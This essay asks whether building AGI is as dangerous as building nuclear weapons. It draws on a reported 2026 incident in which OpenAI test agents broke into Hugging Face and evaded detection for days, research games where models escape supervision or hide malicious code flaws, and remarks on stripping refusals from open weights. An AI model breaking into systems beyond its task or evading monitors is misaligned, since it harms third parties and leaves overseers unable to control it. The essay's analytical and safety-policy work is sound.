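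This incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agents took what OpenAI calls "limited private data" and that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test, they got in one another's way, and people shut them down. Some refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". All of them had instructions to hack something, which a system doing a company's accounts would not have. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public product, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

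So anyone who thought extinction unlikely before July 2026 has little reason to change their mind. But the incident should worry those who assumed that a developer could keep a dangerous system in the laboratory while deciding what to do with it. It is also better evidence about the danger of early attempts than about the danger of amateurs, since OpenAI is one of the best-funded developers.

The figures are best treated as approximate, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts and describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

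### Does the maker understand and control it?

Nuclear physicists could predict roughly what a bomb would do before they built one, and during the Manhattan Project they used the same physics to check that the first explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a system will do before they build it. After the attack, OpenAI worked out why its agents had behaved as they did by reading records of their reasoning.

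OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. One of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI was already monitoring agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in the evaluation. It says that its current monitoring system, which it improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The lack of control was therefore partly due to carelessness, which is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

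Engineers can also lock a bomb with a permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone without the right code from using the weapon. The United States shared this device with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that each country would be glad for its competitors to have. The idea is attractive, but an AI system, unlike a warhead, can look for a way around its lock, as the agents in July did for days.

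Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. They argue that a system has to perform well on unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense will fail early and its makers will redesign it. They admit that a system might behave well only until it has enough power, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining the system's internal workings and using other AI systems to help detect deception.

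Their account fits fairly well with what happened after the attack, when OpenAI locked away the model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and began changing its methods. But it doesn't fit the attack itself, which happened during one of the early tests that are supposed to make later uses safe. Learning from failure works as long as the failures are small. In this respect AGI looks more dangerous than a bomb, because its makers know less about what they have made.

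### Scarce materials

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Klyman and Piliero consider advanced chips a real counterpart for AI, and call it fortunate that both technologies depend on physical inputs. They estimate that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium. They accept that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have.

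The last point seems to me the decisive one for this comparison, and it is easiest to see with numbers.

 

Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that having an AI model watch all 100 million security cameras in America, at one frame every ten seconds, would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, so the annual cost would fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. These figures are for running a model, and the cost of training one need not fall at the same rate. Uranium shows no similar trend, because better techniques can't make a kilogram of it do ten times as much each year.

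In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation, or limiting how many actors hold a dangerous technology, was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they are so hard to build without enriched uranium. They think non-proliferation can delay the wide availability of similar AI abilities by a few months at most. AGI is therefore harder to restrict than a bomb because its inputs are less scarce, though governments can still use chips to exert some control over the most expensive projects.

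### Copying and inspection

Each nuclear bomb needs its own supply of fuel, but a trained model can be copied onto a few storage drives, and a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once, as OpenAI did in July. This ease of copying increases the danger and means that discouragement has to come before a model is available to download. Persuading a country to give up one of its warheads is still useful after the warhead is built, but persuading a developer to withdraw a model achieves almost nothing once strangers have downloaded it.

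Nuclear programmes are also easier to detect. Intelligence agencies can watch for movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, and they have only a few countries to watch. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Large data centres are visible too, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that monitoring them becomes less practical as training gets cheaper.

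An inspector has to find the building and also know whether what goes on inside is dangerous. In July, OpenAI itself didn't know. Its security alert came on 19 July, about a week after the attack began, although the company owned the computers and had records of what the agents were doing. An outside inspector who visited on 12 July would probably have seen an ordinary evaluation.

### Peaceful uses

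A government can permit nuclear power while forbidding most of the steps towards a bomb. The United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive fuel for power stations and agree not to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero find no similar line between civilian and weapons uses of AI, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler thinks the comparison fails because even people who are terrified of AI admit that it has good uses, while a nuclear bomb has none. This is a fair objection to treating all AI work as wicked. Discouraging researchers would delay some of AI's benefits, which might include new medicines, but those benefits do not make AI less dangerous.

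Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes a more careful version of the argument. He was replying to Thompson, and to a 2024 memo in which the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner likened letting a start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Patel rejects the comparison for two reasons. The first is that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI, like industrialisation, changes the whole economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including nuclear ones, and free societies restricted those weapons without handing every factory to the state. Patel would likewise ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a person carried them out.

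His second reason is that several companies can build advanced AI, so no single one can force a government to meet its demands. But he agrees that an organisation should not be a private company if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead might let it take over the world.

Patel argues well against the state seizing or commanding AI companies. His argument is weaker against the claim that building AGI is dangerous, which he doesn't really dispute. He calls the development of superintelligence terrifying and thinks nobody is qualified to oversee it. His remedy, banning harmful acts, also assumes that harm comes from what people do with AI. Unlike a steam engine, though, AI agents can break into another company's systems to look for things they can use. The attack on Hugging Face was exactly the kind of act he would ban, but no person had decided to commit it,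 so a ban could only have given the agents' makers a reason to be careful.

Narayanan takes a similar view of the history. He told Persuasion that AI may change society as much as electricity did, and that calling it a "normal technology" doesn't mean it is dull or minor. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky more about whether people will remain in control of AI than about how important it will be.

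### Does deterrence work?

Deterrence works on someone who has something to lose and expects punishment. A government that launches nuclear missiles can expect missiles in return. Klyman and Piliero list mutual assured destruction as a feature that AI and nuclear weapons share, but they do not explain how it would work for AI. Fear of retaliation might keep a state from attacking another country's power grid, if that country could do the same in reply.

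Deterrence does little to prevent misalignment. The builder of a misaligned system doesn't intend an attack, so threats can only make him more careful. He goes ahead because he expects to be right, even though a mistake could kill everyone, including him, and no court or army can threaten him with anything worse.

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. A similar delay between two nuclear powers could lead one to retaliate against the wrong country.

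Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Last year's AI may not protect a state from rivals with newer systems in the way that an old bomb can deter a state with new ones. They acknowledge that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage.

| Property | Is AGI more dangerous than a bomb? | Is it harder to restrict? |
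|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Possibly, but unproven | Yes, with no Hiroshima to persuade people |
| Making or using | Yes, harm can begin in testing | Yes, rules about use come too late |
| Understanding and control | Yes | Yes, there is no agreed test of safety |
| Scarce materials | Little direct effect | Yes, though chips help for now |
| Copying | Yes | Yes, above all after publication |
| Visibility | Yes, makers may miss warnings | Yes, especially as training gets cheaper |
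| Peaceful uses | No, and some uses could prevent harm | Yes, because restriction costs more |
| Deterrence | Yes for accidents, less clearly for states | Yes |

Klyman and Piliero, like Horowitz and Kahn, reject the nuclear model mainly because AI spreads too easily for it to work. As the right-hand column shows, this objection counts against premise 5, that discouragement lowers the total risk. It doesn't show that AGI is safe, since a technology as harmful as a bomb but harder to contain would be worse than a bomb.

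### Reactors, pathogens and factories

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with otherwise harmless AI. Countries raced to build weapons, but not in the same way to build reactors, because a country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the damage itself. Public anger after accidents then held the industry back. Anthropic has also suggested that rules for the most advanced AI may need to look like those for nuclear energy or finance. Under this comparison, engineers can keep working if they have a licence, submit to inspection and pay for the damage they cause. Patel worries that officials would abuse such powers, since a phrase like "catastrophic risk" is vague enough to cover a model that criticises the government's tariffs.

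The comparison with a reactor works for an accident that stays near its source. It works poorly for the July attack, because the damage reached another company over the internet and the attack happened before OpenAI had put the model to any ordinary use.

Research on dangerous pathogens is a better comparison for that attack. A virus can escape from a laboratory by accident and then copy itself. Scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous for a defensible reason, such as learning how to protect people from it, and OpenAI was likewise testing its models partly to learn what safeguards they needed. The parallel is limited because a model, unlike a virus, can plan its escape and is sold to customers for work such as writing software. But in both cases the right question is whether the laboratory can contain what it makes. Klyman and Piliero suggest that developers assess risks in secure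 facilities, to standards like those for work on lethal pathogens.

This is probably the most useful comparison for the dispute about independent builders. Experimenting with a weak model at home is like growing harmless bacteria at a school, which nobody objects to. The comparison does give a strong reason to object when anyone builds a highly capable system without adequate containment, and that objection would have applied to OpenAI in July.

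Comparisons with other technologies suggest different policies. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists the agreements that followed three earlier technologies: a convention with its own enforcement organisation for chemical weapons, a convention with limited enforcement for biological weapons, and a non-proliferation treaty for fission. Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software as a danger to law enforcement but later backed down, and that encryption became the basis of online banking. They also mention dynamite, which terrorists used widely and which led Americans to accept more government surveillance.

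They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. For example, hospitals would fix flaws in their software before attackers found them, and companies that make DNA to order would check what their customers were buying. They argue that non-proliferation leaves everyone exposed if it fails once, such as when a thief publishes a model's weights. They would also promote open models and competition, at least cautiously, so that defenders everywhere have good tools.

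Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this last policy is a gamble. Spreading powerful AI widely helps if the main danger is people misusing it or a few companies controlling it, but it could also make it more likely that someone releases a superintelligence nobody can control. Restricting AI to a few builders could reduce that risk but worsen the other two. They doubt a compromise between the two policies would work, and they advise governments to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

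## How much risk of catastrophe may a builder accept?

The argument against AGI builders has one close nuclear precedent. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the physicists designing the bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. The danger came from the test itself, with no enemy involved, and they had to decide whether to go ahead.

### The atmosphere

According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, suggested in 1942 that the heat of a fission bomb might fuse hydrogen atoms in air and water into helium. The energy released by this fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse as well, and the reaction could spread around the planet.

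Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the calculation in LA-602, a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. They compared how fast very hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it, because the reaction would die out if the losses were always larger than the gains. The gain comes mainly from reactions between nitrogen nuclei. The loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and radiate it away. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes.

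Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In one version they counted every collision as a reaction. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that even then "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains". The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce those. The physicists still wanted more research because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

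LA-602 dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, so nobody could have relied on it when deciding to go ahead. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, probably with similar reasoning.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, had a simpler argument. In an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished long afterwards, Bethe (2020) pointed out that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars. Even in the sun, protons and carbon react so slowly that the carbon would last several million years. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* reports an interview in which the journalist John Horgan asked Bethe whether he had been completely certain before the test. Bethe said he had, and that he worried only that the bomb's initiator might not work.

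### Compton's limit

Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, supposedly decided that it should continue only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. This account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test.

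The figure is doubtful. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, and in his later version writes that Compton "allegedly" said this. A 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest. LA-602 doesn't help to choose between them, because it compares energy gains with energy losses and gives no probability.

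A limit of three in a million would also have to cover the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance of a serious error in their reasoning, and a one in a hundred chance that the atmosphere would ignite if they had made such an error. Together these give a risk of ten in a million, more than three times the limit, however reassuring the calculation was. Bomb designers did make large errors. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to release as much energy as four to six million tons of TNT, and it released about fourteen million, according to a 1954 article in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. The size of an explosion is harder to predict than whether air can burn, but the error is still a reason to distrust very small probabilities.

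### A Compton constant for AI

AGI builders can't copy the physicists' calculation. Air doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, as an AGI might, and stars gave the physicists a natural example of conditions more extreme than those around the bomb. The physicists could also assume the worst about nitrogen and still find that the atmosphere was safe. A builder who assumes the worst about everything he doesn't know will conclude that any sufficiently capable system has terrible goals, hides them and evades its safeguards, so the exercise can't help him tell a safe design from a lethal one.

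In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues suggest estimating the risk from experiments instead. Their "Compton constant" is the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. They studied one plan for keeping control, in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones.

The researchers had AI models play four games in which one side tried to escape supervision and the other tried to stop it. In one game, a model hid a malicious flaw in a computer program and another model looked for it. The researchers then rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a player 400 points behind an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

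They used the results to estimate how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company, 10% for the hidden flaw, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a liar), and 51.7% for judging a debate, where random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

The researchers also worked out what happens if people run the same risk repeatedly. If each test of control has a probability *p* of permanent failure, and the tests come at intervals of *τ*, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is

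(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

If a builder runs one test a year and each test carries a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of keeping control falls to half after about six and a half years. With a risk of three in a million per test, it would take about 231,000 years.

The formula is easy to apply, but nobody knows *p*. Engels and colleagues admit that their games are simplified, that they told the models to be deceptive, and that failures in real supervision may not be independent. They hope to repeat the work in realistic settings. Even then, a developer would have to extrapolate from systems that people can test safely to one that may be dangerous because it differs from them.

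Expert opinion can't fill the gap either, because estimates vary widely. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate of 10–20% from Dario Amodei, a negligible one from Yann LeCun, and one from Geoffrey Hinton high enough that loss of control would be the default outcome. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, puts the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The article adds that nobody can test such predictions. A Compton constant published alone would mainly make a guess look like a measurement, but it would be worth publishing with the developer's reasoning, because others could then criticize that reasoning.

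### What tiny risks add up to

A project's expected deaths are the number of people it could kill multiplied by the chance that it kills them. With 8 billion people alive, a three in a million risk of killing everyone comes to 24,000 expected deaths. Compton's limit would therefore allow an experiment as bad on average as wiping out a town, even though the limit sounds extremely strict.

FinalState's critics gave him roughly a one in ten million chance of building AGI. If success were certain to kill all eight billion people, his attempt would carry 800 expected deaths. No city would license a hobby that killed 800 people on average. If these figures are right, FinalState should have stopped even though he was almost sure to fail.

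The obvious reply is that someone made up the probability. If the chance is one in ten billion rather than one in ten million, expected deaths fall to 0.8, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. The conclusion therefore depends on which number someone picks. The same method could also justify the project, since a believer can invent a one in ten million chance that it saves everyone from disease.

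Regulators do act on small probabilities. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one in 100,000 per hour for fatal aircraft accidents and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. But engineers can compare such limits with flight records and component tests. The objection to the one-in-ten-million figure is that no such evidence supports it, which seems a good reason not to condemn a hobbyist on that figure alone.

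Someone who refuses to let invented tiny probabilities decide anything can still object to the risks taken by the large laboratories, because the builders themselves put those risks in whole percentages. Amodei's own estimate starts at 10%, which would mean 800 million expected deaths if losing control meant that everyone died. If he were too pessimistic by a factor of a thousand, the figure would still be 800,000.

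### Who has to prove what?

Goertzel wanted his critics to show that AGI would probably be destructive, while Yudkowsky wanted builders to show that it wouldn't be. Neither side can prove its case yet, so whether anyone may build AGI depends on who has the burden of proof. Nobody may build it if builders must prove it safe, but if critics must prove it dangerous, anyone may build it, and the proof might not come until a catastrophe happens.

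Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, faced a similar question in 1946, before an underwater atomic test. He admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics and had no evidence that the test would ignite the sea. But he thought the arguments for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider, and he feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the case for safety was flimsy.

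Bridgman was right to put the burden of proof on the people planning the test. They had chosen to run it, they knew most about it, and nobody could have undone a mistake. The same reasons apply to AGI builders. But a burden of proof is fair only if somebody could in principle meet it, and, as Goertzel complained, nobody could meet a requirement that AGI be "provably safe". A mathematician can prove that a program never opens a network connection, but to prove that it never harms anyone she would need an exact definition of harm. The definition would have to cover the patient who follows bad medical advice and the clerk who loses his job, and people disagree about whether either counts as harm.

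Engineers in other dangerous industries use a looser standard called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The builder has to make this argument but doesn't have to show that the system is certain to be safe. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning only that a system poses no unacceptable risk.

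### Risk without consent

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a reason not to let builders decide how much risk to accept, even though they risk their own lives too. It finds that a risk of a few percent can surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. This is presumably because they want the longer life that AGI might bring them and don't count future generations.

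A builder who risks catastrophe also endangers other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of playing with people's lives.

Lack of consent can't be enough to condemn a project, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. We accept this because the risk is small, most of us benefit from roads, and the law sets limits and makes drivers pay for the harm they cause. A builder who might kill everyone can't offer compensation, and no government has set a limit on the risk he may impose. Asking all 8 billion people for permission would be impossible, but a public decision about the acceptable risk would answer much of the objection that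 they never consented. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for something like this when it calls for strong public support.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

People who would die while the builders wait haven't consented to the delay either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day.

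In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

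This model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, but few critics of early attempts want it never to be built. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research gradually reduces the risk. The best delay is then usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but useful progress, because a short wait is enough if the research is fast and waiting gains little if it is hopeless. Under many of his assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

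Bostrom's figures can support a good deal of caution. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of humanity. Suppose that building now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Waiting a year would then save lives if it cut the risk to about 19.3%. Bostrom's own model uses a higher constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people 40 years on average, so the risk would have to fall to about 18%. Either way, a year of useful safety work might well justify the wait.

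The calculation also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so anyone who gives them weight should accept much less risk. Bostrom warns in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out other factors that matter to the best timing overall. One LessWrong reader still expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed, though the reader thought it had almost no relevance to policy. Haggstrom, who is 58 and would like to reach 65, writes in *Full speed ahead* that the paper's position is abhorrent in present circumstances.

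Building AGI is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, because each of us will eventually die if we do nothing. But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent and risks only that patient's life. The case for building soon applies only to someone with a real chance of success, so it does little to justify a hobbyist's attempt.

### What laboratories say they owe

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation would ideally be a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is harder to assess rigorously than aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected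 complexity.

卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave, and how the company contains and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to an important alert in time.

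OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it had introduced safety cases and was training its most advanced models without live internet access. These are real duties that put the burden of proof on the builder. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

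The guidelines are still rules that a company sets for itself. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, two employees told executives the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives ignored them. A veto offers little protection if the people who hold it want to meet a release date. The method is also immature. Researchers have proposed a safety case for deploying powerful AI that may be misaligned, based on measures to control it, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated one.

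An independent builder could meet some of OpenAI's requirements. He can unplug his computer from the internet more easily than a company can isolate a data centre, and he can ask a knowledgeable friend to write the dissenting report. Monitoring is harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring takes extra computing equal to about 20% of the activity that OpenAI monitors, which he might manage. But OpenAI also expects its staff to pause a run if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, and one person can't respond to alerts while he is asleep. He also can't provide several senior reviewers who each hold an independent veto.

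Most small projects don't need all this. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a template for developers whose models are not among the most capable. It starts with preliminary tests that take little effort and reserves more demanding measures for models that turn out to be more capable. A hobbyist could run the preliminary tests and argue that his system is too weak to do serious harm. That would be a good safety case for nearly every hobby project, but a builder who expects to produce AGI can't use it, because it stops being true if he succeeds.

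## Could one person or a small group build a dangerous system?

A hobbyist's project is safe because it is weak, but he might be able to build a stronger system in one of three ways. He could train a large model from scratch, as the big companies do. He could download an open-weight model and modify or use it. Or he could find a new technique that needs far less computation. Premise 4 of the numbered argument, that an independent attempt has a real chance of success, is much more plausible for some of these methods than for others.

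### Training a model from nothing

Suppose the hobbyist rents eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that many companies use to train AI. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so suppose he gets 40% of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, he would have

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Renting a machine with eight H100 GPUs for months is expensive, but some individuals could afford it. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who paid about $73 for three hours on such a machine. At that price, 90 days would cost about $52,000.

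Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 20,000 times what the hobbyist has, and it would cost about $1 billion at the same hourly price. Grok 4 dates from mid-2025 and companies rarely publish these figures, so the gap is probably larger by now. A start-up with $5 million to spend would fall short by a factor of only about 200.

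The gap shrinks because developers keep finding better methods and better data, and so need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* every year, the hobbyist's eight chips could match Grok 4 after

ln(20,000) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated a three-fold fall each year, using data from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, and its main method gave a six-fold fall. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. A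 weighted average of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, gives a 60-fold fall, while the median slope gives 16-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Uncertainty | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and others, 2024 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) | 9 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2 to 50 (95% range across model families) | 5.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2 to 200 (80% interval around its forecast of 20) | 2.4 |

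Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why the ranges are so wide. Few companies reveal how much computation they used, so researchers often fit these lines to a handful of points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that happened every month, the improvement over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At those rates, the hobbyist would wait 4.3 years, with a range of 2.5 to 14.

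A hobbyist who matched Grok 4 would still be behind the leading companies. They use the better methods too, and Epoch AI estimates that they have increased the computation used for their leading models about five-fold a year since 2020. If this continues, the hobbyist will fall further behind them even as he gets closer to any fixed level of ability. Grok 4 also isn't AGI. If AGI needed 100 times as much computation with the same methods, he would have to wait another 2.6 years at the six-fold rate. A large company would almost certainly build it years before him.

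Some of the measured progress also doesn't help a person who starts from nothing. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which someone must build first. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier, larger model, BERT, with 3% of the computation.

Other improvements mainly help people with a lot of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These experiments were tiny, and applying their results to modern training runs requires a very long extrapolation. If the extrapolation is right, though, part of what looks like steady invention is companies getting more out of a few old ideas by spending more.

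### GPT-2 as a check

In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Training it cost about $43,000. By January 2026, according to Karpathy's figures, his small open-source project nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $52,000 after about 11 years.

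Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the 600-fold fall might consist of a factor of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the program to its machine and 8 from better data. He admits that he has no experience of training language models. His split is a guess, but the hardware figure fits the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Without the hardware gains, the improvement is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, the 20,000-fold gap would take 15 years to close.

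GPT-2 may be too small to benefit from the improvements that matter most in large training runs, so 1.9 is probably too low for a model like Grok 4. The price of matching GPT-2 also depends on what counts as a match. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost at around $20, lower than Karpathy's later figure.

The check still makes it hard to believe that a 60-fold yearly improvement could last. OpenAI trained GPT-4, mostly in 2022, with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After four years of improvement at that rate, eight H100s could train an equally good model in about eight minutes. In March 2026, Bansal (2026) reported in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that nanochat needed about two hours on such a machine to match GPT-2, a far weaker model than GPT-4.

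### Hobbyists with AI assistants

AI systems could speed up this progress by doing the research themselves. Karpathy tried this on a small scale in his autoresearch project, in which an AI coding agent looked for ways to train a small language model faster. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

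An 11% gain is impressive for two days of work that didn't need Karpathy's attention, and a few years ago it would have taken a team. But making up a factor of 20,000 would take about 95 successive gains of that size. At one every two days, that would take about six months, though the easy improvements run out, and changes that help a small model often fail on a large one. METR (2026) treats autoresearch as an anecdote and looks for better evidence in public contests, where researchers can compare agents' contributions with years of human progress. Karpathy is also one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, so his results are weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same agent.

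If AI automates AI research, the Epoch AI essay estimates about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year, which would more than close the hobbyist's gap. According to the essay, a shortage of computing power will probably prevent this. Even if it did happen, the new methods would probably appear first inside a large company, and the hobbyist would benefit only if the company published them or somebody stole them.

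### Starting from someone else's weights

Downloading a model would be much quicker for the hobbyist than training one. On the Singapore document's figures, a downloaded model would put him at most a year behind the best closed models, whereas training an equivalent from scratch would take him years even on optimistic assumptions. He also wouldn't need to understand how the developer made it.

Once someone has a model's weights, no company can read their conversations with it or close their account. They can remove the model's refusals, train it further on their own material, or connect it to other software and let it act as an agent.

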